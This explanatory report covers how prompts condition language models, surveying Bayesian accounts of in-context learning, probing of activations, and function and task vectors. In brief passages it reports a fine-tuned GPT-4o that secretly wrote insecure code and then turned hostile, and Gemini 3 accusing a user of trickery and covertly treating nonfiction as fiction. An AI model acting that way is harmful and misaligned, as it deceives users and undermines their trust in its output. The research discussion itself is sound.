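# What a prompt selects in a language model

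## What does it mean to say that a prompt selects a conditional distribution?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given some starting text, called the prompt, it computes how likely each possible next piece is. A program then draws one piece, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The prompt includes what the user types, along with any standing instructions from the developer, worked examples, and earlier turns of the conversation. The network's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same from one prompt to the next, yet they can produce a sonnet after one prompt and a tax calculation after another. People often describe the model as holding a probability distribution over all texts, and the prompt as selecting a conditional distribution from it, which gives the probabilities of what follows, given what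 is already there.

### Tokens and training

Models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or a fragment of one. Each model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the company's account of a family of models that anyone can download, gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a context (the longest text the model can take in at once) of 131,072. For a prompt z and a continuation x, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) writes the probability of the whole continuation as a product of next-token probabilities:

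p(x | z) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | z, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose that after some prompt the model gives the token "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and that once "Paris" has been added, it gives a full stop a probability of 0.5. The continuation then begins "Paris." with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Generation ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token.

Every factor in the product depends on everything before it, so a small early difference can spread. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with the dates of 2024, changing only the current date in the system prompt, the block of instructions that a chat service places before the user's text and usually hides. Accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, none of which had anything to do with the date, and by up to 14 on school mathematics.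 No date was good for models in general. Asking one model to reason step by step made it more sensitive to the date, because the date changed the first few tokens of the reasoning and the later tokens depended on those. Comparing the best and worst dates of a year exaggerates the typical effect. For one Llama model on a standard test, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of mean accuracy, about the same as across six rewordings of the system instruction. Still, the prompt that selects the distribution is the whole string of tokens, including those the user never sees.

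In pre-training, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This produces a base model, which only continues documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a prompt alone can get helpful answers from such a model. The prompt formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and starts with examples of helpful answers (one early prompt used fourteen conversations), so the most likely continuation of the assistant's turn is a helpful answer. The paper describes this as conditioning the model "in the sense of probability distributions", since the weights don't change.

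Post-training changes the weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on sample answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly refines an assistant character the base model could already produce. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, leaves open whether that will stay true as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

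### The transformer in brief

Nearly all of these models are transformers. The network turns each token in the context into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step first lets every position draw information from earlier positions. The network computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one, and the better a key matches the query, the more information the current position takes from that key's position. Many of these lookups run in parallel, in units called attention heads. The gpt oss models have 64 query heads in each layer. A small feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to its input vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

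An activation is the vector at a given layer and position. After the final layer, the network converts the activation at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Since the weights are fixed, a prompt can affect the continuation only through the model's activations. If a prompt sets a task, a tone or an imagined author, some pattern in the activations must encode it while the model runs. Researchers can look for that pattern, though it may not be simple or confined to one place.

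### Fixing tokens and fixing properties

Write π(x) for the probability that a model gives to a complete text x. To condition on some property c is to discard every text that lacks the property and rescale the rest so that they sum to one:

π(x | c(x)) = π(x) / (total probability of all texts with property c)

A prompt is a special case of this, in which c specifies only the values of certain tokens. Suppose a toy model can produce only four texts.

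| Text | π(x) | First word is "good" | Last word is "film" | Anything except "bad meal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good film | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| bad film | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| good meal | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| bad meal | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle columns condition on a fixed token. The last column is also a valid conditional distribution, but no choice of fixed words produces it. "Contains no violence" is the same sort of property in real text, and whether prompts can still get close to such conditionals is a separate question. Some conditionals are hard to sample from by any method. For example, a text that opens with the prime factors of a very large number is easy to recognise but nearly impossible to sample without knowing the factors.

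The definition allows the fixed tokens to be anywhere in the text, as the "film" column illustrates. In practice, a prompt to an ordinary left-to-right transformer is a prefix, because each position attends only to earlier ones. Computing the exact distribution over a ten-token gap from the sentence that follows it would require scoring every possible filling, about 10⁵³ of them with the gpt oss vocabulary. Lu, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language*, avoid this by placing copies of the fixed tokens at the front of the sequence, labelled with their true positions, so that every later position can attend to them. Masked diffusion models, the subject of *From Interface to Inference* (2026), learn to predict blanked-out tokens at any position and so accept fixed tokens anywhere, although Lu and colleagues point out that one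 cannot tractably compute the probability such a model gives to a text.

A prompt selects a conditional distribution by construction. A left-to-right model defines π(x), the probability of a text, as the product of its next-token probabilities, so the probabilities it gives after a prefix are the conditional distribution given that prefix. This would be true even of a network with random weights. The further claim that this distribution resembles anything in the world can be false. For example, the model's probabilities after the opening lines of a medical trial report may not match what actually tends to follow such lines. Training supports the further claim for prompts that look like the training text, but much less for prompts that look like nothing in it.

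Some inputs that steer a model fall outside the definition. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that a developer trains by gradient descent and feeds to the model in place of token embeddings, so it contains no tokens to condition on. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) formally treats prompting as conditioning a Bayesian predictor, but it also reports experiments in which soft prompts worked on untrained networks, by moving activations in ways that no real tokens can.

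### Measuring how far a prompt moves the distribution

The standard measure of how far one distribution p lies from another distribution q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over all outcomes v. With no prompt, the toy model's second word is "film" or "meal" with probability 0.5 each. After "good", the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence of the prompted distribution from the unprompted one is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13. Identical distributions would give zero. Swapping p and q gives about 0.14, so the direction matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

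If p is a distribution π over whole texts conditioned on a property c, then p gives each text with that property its probability under π divided by the total probability of c. KL(p ‖ π) is therefore minus the logarithm of that total. Texts beginning with "good" have a total probability of 0.4, so conditioning on them gives a divergence of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The rarer the property, the larger the divergence. KL(π ‖ p) is infinite, because π gives probability to texts that p rules out.

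*Features as Rewards* (2026) applies the KL formula token by token to compare a model before and after training. To compare two prompts, *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2. This bound matters because KL divergence can become arbitrarily large when a few tokens, such as the first fragment of a film title, are likely after one prompt and almost impossible after the other. The prompts in that study differed in whether they contained cues to the user's identity. In the high-divergence cases that the researchers inspected, the top 20 tokens, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000, accounted for over 90% of the difference, and they were the beginnings of content words associated with the identity. *Language Model Maps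 for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses the term "prompt shift" for systematic changes of this kind, such as those caused by adding "Let's think step by step" to many prompts at once.

### Observation conditionals

A divergence measures the size of a change but doesn't explain its cause. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) offers one explanation, in which a language model predicts what a set of cameras will show. The "camera" is the entire process by which events in the world become tokens in the training data: somebody writes something, it goes online, a crawler collects it, and a filter keeps it. In this account, a prompt is evidence that the camera recorded this particular text. The model infers which states of the world would most likely have led to that recording, and uses them to predict what the camera would record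 next.

They call this an observation conditional, because it fixes what text is observed but not the facts behind that text. For example, one can condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there.

Their main example concerns Hubinger himself. Suppose the prompt includes a report that he has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. That explanation is less likely given that he grew up in the Bay Area, so a model with that information might instead infer an earthquake, one of the few events that even a very good predictor would not have foreseen. The same prompt leads the two models to describe different worlds, so a prompt tested on a weaker model may select a different distribution in a stronger one.

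Hubinger and colleagues also tried the idea on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research group in the field, the model wrote an introduction that presented the document as a full solution. These are single samples from a model that had already been post-trained, so they illustrate the point more than they prove it. Hubinger and colleagues also note that the longer title selects a document presented as a solution, which may have little to do with the best solution the model could produce.

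Researchers disagree about how literally to take this picture. Hubinger and colleagues list it beside several rivals, including the view that a language model is a loose collection of heuristics with no unified model of the world behind them. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) offers relevant evidence. The researchers measured which year a model treats as the present in two ways. They asked the model for the year, and they gave it fragments such as "In 2019 there" to see whether "was" or "will" came next, which shows where the model's grammar puts the boundary between past and future. In 13 base models, that boundary fell, on average, within a year of the end of the training data. When the prompt stated a different year, the year the models reported changed to match in 94.6% of cases, over 351 target years, while the year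 implied by the verbs changed in 1.7%.

If the model used a single estimate of the date for all its text, the prompt should have changed both parts of its behaviour. It changed one and hardly affected the other. One fact is limited evidence for a general conclusion, but this is about as simple a fact as a prompt can state.

### Two questions and a yardstick

Most people choose a prompt by writing one, looking at the output and revising. Software can do this on a larger scale by generating many prompts, scoring their outputs and keeping the prompts that score best, without examining the network. Reinforcement learning also works from scored outputs, and it is known to find outputs that score well but aren't what the designers wanted. We can therefore ask whether searching for prompts by their outputs alone is effectively reinforcement learning without changes to the weights, and so has the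 same fault.

The other question is whether there is an alternative. Someone who understood what a prompt selects inside the network could choose prompts on that basis or correct the selection directly. This report uses four tests of that understanding, which were devised for this purpose and are not a standard from the literature.

1. Reading: can researchers tell from the activations, before the model answers, which task, author or situation the prompt has set? Restating the words of the prompt would not count.
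2. Prediction: given a prompt that nobody has run, can they say what it will select, and do better than a careful person guessing from the wording?
3. Production: can they leave the prompt alone, change something inside the network, and get the behaviour that a different prompt would have produced? Van Adrichem and colleagues managed a small case. In a model called OLMo2-7B they replaced one component of the activation at a year's last token with the same component from a run on another year, and the tense of the next verb changed accordingly. In early layers the swap also worked with components taken from four-digit numbers that were not dates, so the component encoded something broader than a year.
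4. Error detection: can they notice when the model has inferred the wrong thing from a prompt? Google's Gemini 3, whose pre-training data ran only through 2024, provides an example. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts how the researcher Andrej Karpathy told it the true date and got back accusations of trickery, until the model had access to live information. The writer of *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* gave it a nonfiction newsletter to edit, and found in the summary of its reasoning that it was treating the text as "a purely fictional scenario" while working on flow and clarity. An edit made on that assumption could look quite normal, and a reader who saw only the edit would have had no reason to suspect it.

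## Does the model infer a hidden source or task from the prompt?

It is natural to say that Gemini 3, when it treated a nonfiction newsletter as fiction, had misjudged where the text came from. The Bayesian account of prompting turns that way of talking into a formula. It supposes that behind every text lies something unobserved, such as an author, a genre or a task, which researchers call a latent variable and write as θ. The probability of a continuation y after a prompt x is then an average over the possibilities:

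p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | x)

The sum runs over all values of θ. The factor p(y | x, θ) is the probability of the continuation given the prompt and θ. The posterior, p(θ | x), is the probability of θ given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior p(θ), the probability of θ before we see the prompt, multiplied by p(x | θ), the probability that θ would produce that prompt.

### The original model

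The account goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning, which is when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Nobody had trained it to learn from such lists, which look little like ordinary documents. A biography moves from a person's name to their nationality to their occupation, and rarely from one person's nationality to another person's name.

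Xie and colleagues assumed that each training document has a concept θ, drawn at random and kept for the whole document. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. To predict such documents well, a model has to work out from the early sentences which concept is in force. The same ability could then serve for a prompt whose examples share a concept. They proved that the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, on these assumptions:

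- The model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt is one of the concepts behind the training text.
- Only special hidden states emit the separator between examples (a line break, say), and no concept makes separators much likelier than another does.
- Each example begins roughly as text would begin after a separator.
- The prompt's concept allows every transition and every token some probability, and the prior rules out no concept.

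The proof compares each rival concept with the true one. After n examples, the rival's likelihood relative to the true concept's is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r converges to −0.5, twenty examples reduce this relative likelihood by a factor of about 22,000. r is negative only if the tokens within an example provide more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples destroy. Longer examples help because they add information without adding jumps.

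Because of the first assumption, the theorem concerns the training distribution and does not show how a network would do the calculation. Xie and colleagues therefore trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when the training text came from only one concept, and in-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training.

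The theory does not cover some other results. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers predicted ordinary text from the training distribution equally well, but they got 81% and 85% of the prompts right. An LSTM, an older kind of network, got 96%. These prompts are rare in the training distribution, so two networks can predict typical text equally well and still differ in accuracy on the prompts.

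### A worked example

Suppose a passage about plants comes from either a textbook or a parody of one, and textbooks are nine times as common. The reader or model sees one sentence in three pieces. The figures here are invented.

| Next piece of text | Probability if textbook | Probability if parody | Posterior for textbook | Posterior for parody | Probability that a joke follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
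| (none yet) | – | – | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
| "Leaves make sugar from sunlight," | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.947 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| "work without pause" | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.783 | 0.217 | 0.146 |
| "and have never once been thanked." | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.965 | 0.580 |

For the opening piece, we multiply each prior by the probability of the words, which gives 0.9 × 0.010 = 0.009 for the textbook and 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 for the parody. Dividing each product by their sum gives 0.947 and 0.053, which are the priors for the next piece.

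The last column assumes that a joke comes next with probability 0.02 in a textbook and 0.6 in a parody. After two pieces, the average probability of a joke is 0.783 × 0.02 + 0.217 × 0.6, or 0.146. The textbook is still the more likely source, but a joke is about seven times as likely as in a textbook. If the model generates one, the joke joins the context and raises the posterior for parody from 0.217 to 0.89, so a sampled continuation can resolve much of the uncertainty that the prompt left about the source.

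### Task ambiguity

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, give a newer formal version. They define the dominant inferred task θₓ as the value of θ with the highest posterior probability given the prompt x, and task ambiguity as the probability that remains for all the others:

A(x) = 1 − p(θₓ | x)

In the example, the textbook is the dominant source after two pieces of text, with an ambiguity of 0.217, and the parody is dominant after three, with an ambiguity of 0.035. More text can increase ambiguity, as the words "work without pause" did, although Jiao and colleagues prove that text drawn from the same distribution never increases it on average. The inference can be wrong even when ambiguity is low. For example, a parody that read like a serious text throughout would leave very little ambiguity, but the dominant source would be the wrong one.

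Their first result on prompts is that the model's probability for a response differs from the probability under the dominant task alone by at most A(x) plus the error left over from training. This holds because the other tasks have a total weight of A(x), and the probability each gives a response differs from the dominant task's by at most one. After two pieces of the plant sentence, the difference for a joke is 0.146 − 0.02 = 0.126, within the bound of 0.217.

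Examples in the prompt reduce the ambiguity. "Albert Einstein was" could continue with "German", "a physicist" or "wise". If the prompt first says that Tesla was an inventor, Newton a mathematician and Curie a chemist, "physicist" becomes the obvious choice. With m examples, the bound multiplies the original ambiguity by

(e^(2nφ) · c · ε)^m

Here n is the maximum length of the text, φ is an upper limit on how much the text before a separator affects what follows, c is the largest ratio between any two tasks' prior probabilities, and ε grows with the ambiguity of the examples and the question. The ambiguity term shrinks only if the quantity in brackets is below one. With n = 1,000, φ = 0.001 and c = 10, ε would have to be below about 0.014. The examples therefore have to be very clear when some tasks are much more common than others. Jiao and colleagues criticize an earlier analysis for leaving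 out this imbalance and so implying that examples always help, when they often don't.

Their theorem replaces the assumption that the model matches its training distribution exactly with an explicit error term. That is an advance in principle, but the network it describes could not exist, because its width is of the order of the vocabulary size raised to the power n + 1. For the gpt oss vocabulary and a context of only ten tokens (n = 10), that is about 10⁵⁸. The definitions are useful for thinking about real models, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

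### Does the behaviour follow Bayes' rule?

One can write any probability distribution as an average over some θ chosen afterwards, so the formula alone predicts nothing about language models. A model *behaves as if* it were Bayesian if its outputs match those of Bayes' rule for a stated set of tasks and a stated prior. It *computes a posterior* if, in addition, something in its activations represents p(θ | x), changes properly with the evidence, and affects the output. A lookup table with the correct probabilities for every prompt would behave as if it were Bayesian without computing a posterior.

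Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, took the behavioural claim as a premise and used it to estimate GPT-4's priors. They asked the model how long a man of a given age would live, drew a new age at random between 1 and the answer, and asked again, for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. If each answer is a sample from a posterior, the chain settles into the prior. The chains for lifespans settled by round 2 and those for film takings by round 11. These distributions resembled those of people in earlier experiments, and they could explain GPT-4's other judgements better than a uniform prior did. This gives the premise some support, but many repeated procedures of this kind settle into a stable distribution, and that distribution is a prior only if the respondent is Bayesian.

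The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the correct labels in the prompts' examples with random ones. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks fell only slightly. The range of possible labels, the kind of text in the examples and the overall format mattered more than whether the labels were right.

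Whether a Bayesian would also keep answering correctly depends on which tasks it considers possible. Suppose sixteen film reviews are labelled by coin toss, and eight of the labels happen to be right. If the task is sentiment labelling with 95% accuracy, these labels have a probability of 0.95⁸ × 0.05⁸. If the task is to label at random, the probability is 0.5¹⁶, about 590,000 times as large. Even if the odds of random labelling started at one to a thousand, they would rise to about 590 to one. A Bayesian would then guess the next label, whereas the models mostly kept answering correctly.

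A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that training text contains almost no random labelling. If random labelling isn't among the possible tasks, the reviews and the format are enough to identify sentiment labelling, and the theory of Xie and colleagues does let the inputs count as evidence. This reply is fair, but it makes the account much less informative, because whether a behaviour counts as Bayesian then depends on a list of possible tasks that nobody has written down.

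Instructions raise a similar difficulty. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2022) tried more than 30 templates for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models often learned as quickly with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with good ones, while the choice of answer words made a large difference. In most experiments they also fine-tuned the models on a few examples, which could make up for a bad instruction, so the finding is less direct evidence about prompting a model whose weights are fixed.

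Later work found that models differ in how they respond to labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels consistently, so that "positive" marked negative reviews. Small models largely ignored the reversal, while large ones followed it. The result of Min and colleagues therefore does not hold for in-context learning in general. A Bayesian could describe the difference as a weaker prior in the large models, but only after seeing the result.

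In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the context. With few training tasks, the networks behaved like a Bayesian learner whose prior covered only those tasks. When the training tasks were diverse enough, the networks also solved new tasks that such a prior would have excluded. Xie and colleagues saw failures on unseen concepts after training on only five, so those failures may not occur in models trained on far more varied text.

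Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models on data whose order carries no information, such as repeated coin flips. If a Bayesian predictor generates more flips from its own predictions and then predicts again, the new prediction must on average equal the old one. The models violated this rule. No choice of prior can explain such a violation, so for this kind of data it is stronger evidence against exact Bayesian behaviour than the random-label results are.

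### Looking for a posterior in the activations

A network whose outputs depart from Bayes' rule could still contain something like a posterior. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for one in transformers trained on artificial text. The sources of the text were hidden Markov models with three to five states and two or three tokens, simple enough that the researchers could calculate the exact posterior over hidden states, which they call the belief state, after any sequence. With three hidden states, the belief state is three numbers that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one of the sources, these points form a fractal.

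The researchers recorded the network's activations, which are vectors of 64 numbers, and fitted a linear map, called a linear probe, from activations to belief states. The fractal appeared in the probe's output. A probe fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the probe's output collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Another source produced two random bits and then a third that depended on them. For this source, different belief states can imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. The distances between belief states in the network closely matched the true distances, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The activations therefore held more information about the source than the next prediction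 required. The researchers found this information only when they combined the activations of all layers, so a probe on a single layer would have missed it.

Shai and colleagues note that they had not tested whether the network uses this information to perform Bayesian updates. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit problem perfectly but does not represent its belief states linearly. A linear probe can therefore fail to find belief states in a network that predicts as well as any Bayesian.

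Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, carried out the missing intervention. They trained 45 tiny networks, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens in random order. One token stands for a cause with two possible values, and the other two stand for its effects. Each effect matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. When the probability is 0.8, seeing one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 about the cause. Two effects that agree give odds of 16 to 1, and two that disagree cancel out. In one context, they withheld from training the cases where the cause came after both effects, to test whether the networks would extend the rule to them.

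After the attention step, one direction in the activations encoded only which value of the cause the evidence favoured, with zero for a tie. The strength of the evidence came from the final normalisation, which rescales the activation to a standard size before the output. Activations were smaller after two effects than after one, so the rescaling amplified the signal along this direction more after two effects. When Mohammadpour and Franke added different amounts along this direction, the predictions for the cause and for the unseen effect shifted together, closely following the relation Bayes' rule requires.

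This is good evidence that a network computes a posterior, and the researchers call the mechanism an implementation of "genuine Bayesian inference for the task". In the withheld cases, the networks applied a rule of the same form but with the wrong strength. They judged a single effect correctly but gave too little weight to two that agreed, because the activations shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts. Mohammadpour and Franke add that the result doesn't transfer directly to large models.

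### From artificial text to stories

English has no known list of hidden states, so nobody can calculate the correct belief state for an ordinary paragraph. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to text as a model wrote it. At every token, he pushed the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active one changed to a neighbour. Because he knew the writer's probabilities under all eight settings, he could calculate what an ideal observer would infer. He then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these documents.

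A linear probe on the best layer recovered the ideal observer's posterior with an R² of 0.49. The probe's top choice was the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for chance. Most of this performance doesn't depend on having learned how the hidden variable moves. A control network trained on text in which the directions changed at random, instead of moving round the ring, still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52% on the same documents. Jerpelea attributes the 0.08 difference in R² to what the main network learned about the ring. In support, he found that the difference vanished before a document's first change, when the ring order can't yet help.

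Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight states and looked for a ring among the averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders of the states around the ring, the true one fitted best. The best-fitting circle explained 38% of the variation between the averages, so other features of language account for most of it. He did no interventions, so he did not test whether the network uses this arrangement.

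An experiment on an ordinary language model has to do without the ideal observer. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave short synthetic stories to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta. After each sentence, they asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The happiness rating dropped at the fall, sadness rose at the cave, and both reversed at the rescue. The researchers did the same with six genres and six arbitrary concepts.

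Then they gave the model the story without any question and fitted linear probes to its activations at layer 9, using 2,500 stories for training and 500 for testing. The probes predicted the ratings with a root mean square error of 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for arbitrary concepts, so the information was present even when the prompt didn't ask for it. The raw predictions were systematically biased. The researchers removed most of the bias with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from the probe's output to the actual ratings. The order of the raw scores was informative, but their values couldn't be read as ratings without this correction, and a correction fitted on simple children's stories may not hold for other text.

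These ratings also differ from a posterior because they are averages. An average of 0.5 for happiness could mean that the model gives nearly all its probability to a middling rating, or that it splits the probability between ratings of 0 and 10, which would be a very different posterior. The study shows that the model tracks properties of a story as it unfolds, but not that it weighs them by Bayes' rule.

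Bigelow and colleagues showed that the representations affect behaviour by adding a vector for an emotion to the activations, which changed the ratings. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes both this effect and that of prompting with a single Bayesian model. Vectors taken from the probes worked only when added at several layers at once, because later layers undid a change made at a single layer. Pushing towards sadness also raised anger and lowered happiness. Emotions with similar patterns of ratings tended to move together (the correlation between similarity and effect was 0.65), so the researchers could partly predict the side effects.

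### What the latent variable could be in an assistant

In a chat, θ might be the person asking, the task, or the character who answers. Shai and colleagues suggest treating each user as a separate source in the training data, so a model has to infer both who is writing and what state that writer is in. In the persona selection account of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, θ is the character who speaks in the assistant's turns. In Bayesian terms, post-training gives some characters a much higher prior probability, and the prompt provides evidence about which of them is speaking.

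If this is right, evidence about a character in one setting should affect its conduct in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found such an effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to supply insecure code without telling the user. The model also began to give hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training prompts explained that the user wanted insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, but the explanation implied that its author was helpful rather than malicious. Because the experiment changed the model's weights, it is better evidence about what training teaches a model to associate with a character than about what a model infers from a prompt.

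If the model literally inferred a hidden source, the different parts of its behaviour would also have to be consistent with a single speaker. The date experiments of van Adrichem and colleagues count against this literal reading, because stating a year in the prompt changed the year the models reported but hardly ever changed the tense of their verbs.

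## Which parts of the network carry the task a prompt sets?

Given the prompt "Japan: Tokyo; Chile: Santiago; Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo", even though the prompt never mentions capitals. The network computes the next token's probabilities from the activation at the final colon, so the two examples must change that activation, whether or not the model weighs possible tasks as a Bayesian would. For tasks this simple, researchers can describe much of how the examples change it.

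### From the examples to the answer

Each position computes a key, which later positions compare with their queries, and a value, which is the information they take from it. Because no position attends to later ones, the keys and values of the example "Japan: Tokyo" are the same whichever country ends the prompt, so software can compute them once and store them. The examples can affect the answer only through their keys and values.

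At each example's answer, the network gathers information from the country before it, so the activation at "Tokyo" can encode that Tokyo is Japan's capital. Attention heads at the final colon then collect information from the example answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, cite a study by Bakalova and colleagues that traced these two stages in Gemma-2 2B. This information forms a task representation at the colon. In later layers, other heads, which Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads, look up facts about the last country. For Japan, these heads can retrieve "Tokyo", "Japanese" or "kimonos", and the task representation favours the one that fits the task.

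The first mechanism that researchers proposed for learning from examples was simpler. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and predicts that the same token will come next. As Yin and Steinhardt (2025) recount in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Elhage and colleagues identified these heads in 2021. A year later, Olsson and colleagues found that they appear in small models at the same point in training when the models get better at using their context. At the final colon of our prompt, an induction head would attend to the tokens after the earlier colons, "Tokyo" and "Santiago". These tokens are evidence about the task, but copying either one would give the wrong answer.

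### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry the task itself. They ran a model on many prompts that demonstrated a task with examples, and averaged each head's output at the last token. Then they spoiled the prompts by shuffling the example answers, so that Japan might go with Santiago. In a spoiled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured the change:

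effect of a head = P(right answer | spoiled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(right answer | spoiled prompt)

If the replacement raised the probability of "Cairo" from 0.10 to 0.16, for instance, the head's effect would be 0.06. They averaged each head's effect over prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they kept the ten heads with the largest average effects. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task.

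Researchers tested a function vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the layers. Over six tasks, this raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the much larger Llama 2 70B. They counted only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples, so these figures show how much of the examples' effect the vector recovers. In GPT-J, it recovered 83% for capitals but only 20% for turning verbs into the past tense. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. Given "When you think of Netherlands,", GPT-J normally continued with tulips, windmills and cheese. With the capitals vector added, it wrote "you think of Amsterdam".

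The function vectors for capitals and antonyms contain more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues converted the capitals vector directly into token probabilities, the top tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. But when they replaced each vector with a substitute that matched its 100 most likely tokens, accuracy fell from 83% to 58% for capitals and from 48% to 5% for antonyms. Adding a function vector in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that the vector starts a computation that later layers carry out.

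Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the whole activation instead of the output of selected heads. Their prompts gave examples with arrows, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green". They ended each prompt with a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and took the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer as the task vector. Because this vector comes from a dummy question, it can't contain the answer to the real one. They then ran the model on the real question without examples, replacing the activation at its arrow with the task vector. The model kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy it reached with examples, compared with 10 to 20% without the vector.

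They also tested prompts whose examples conflicted with the inserted vector. The examples demonstrated one task, such as giving the last item of a list, while the vector came from another, such as giving the first. The model performed the vector's task in 77 to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of tasks. From that layer on, the answer therefore depends mainly on the task vector, even when the examples are still in the prompt.

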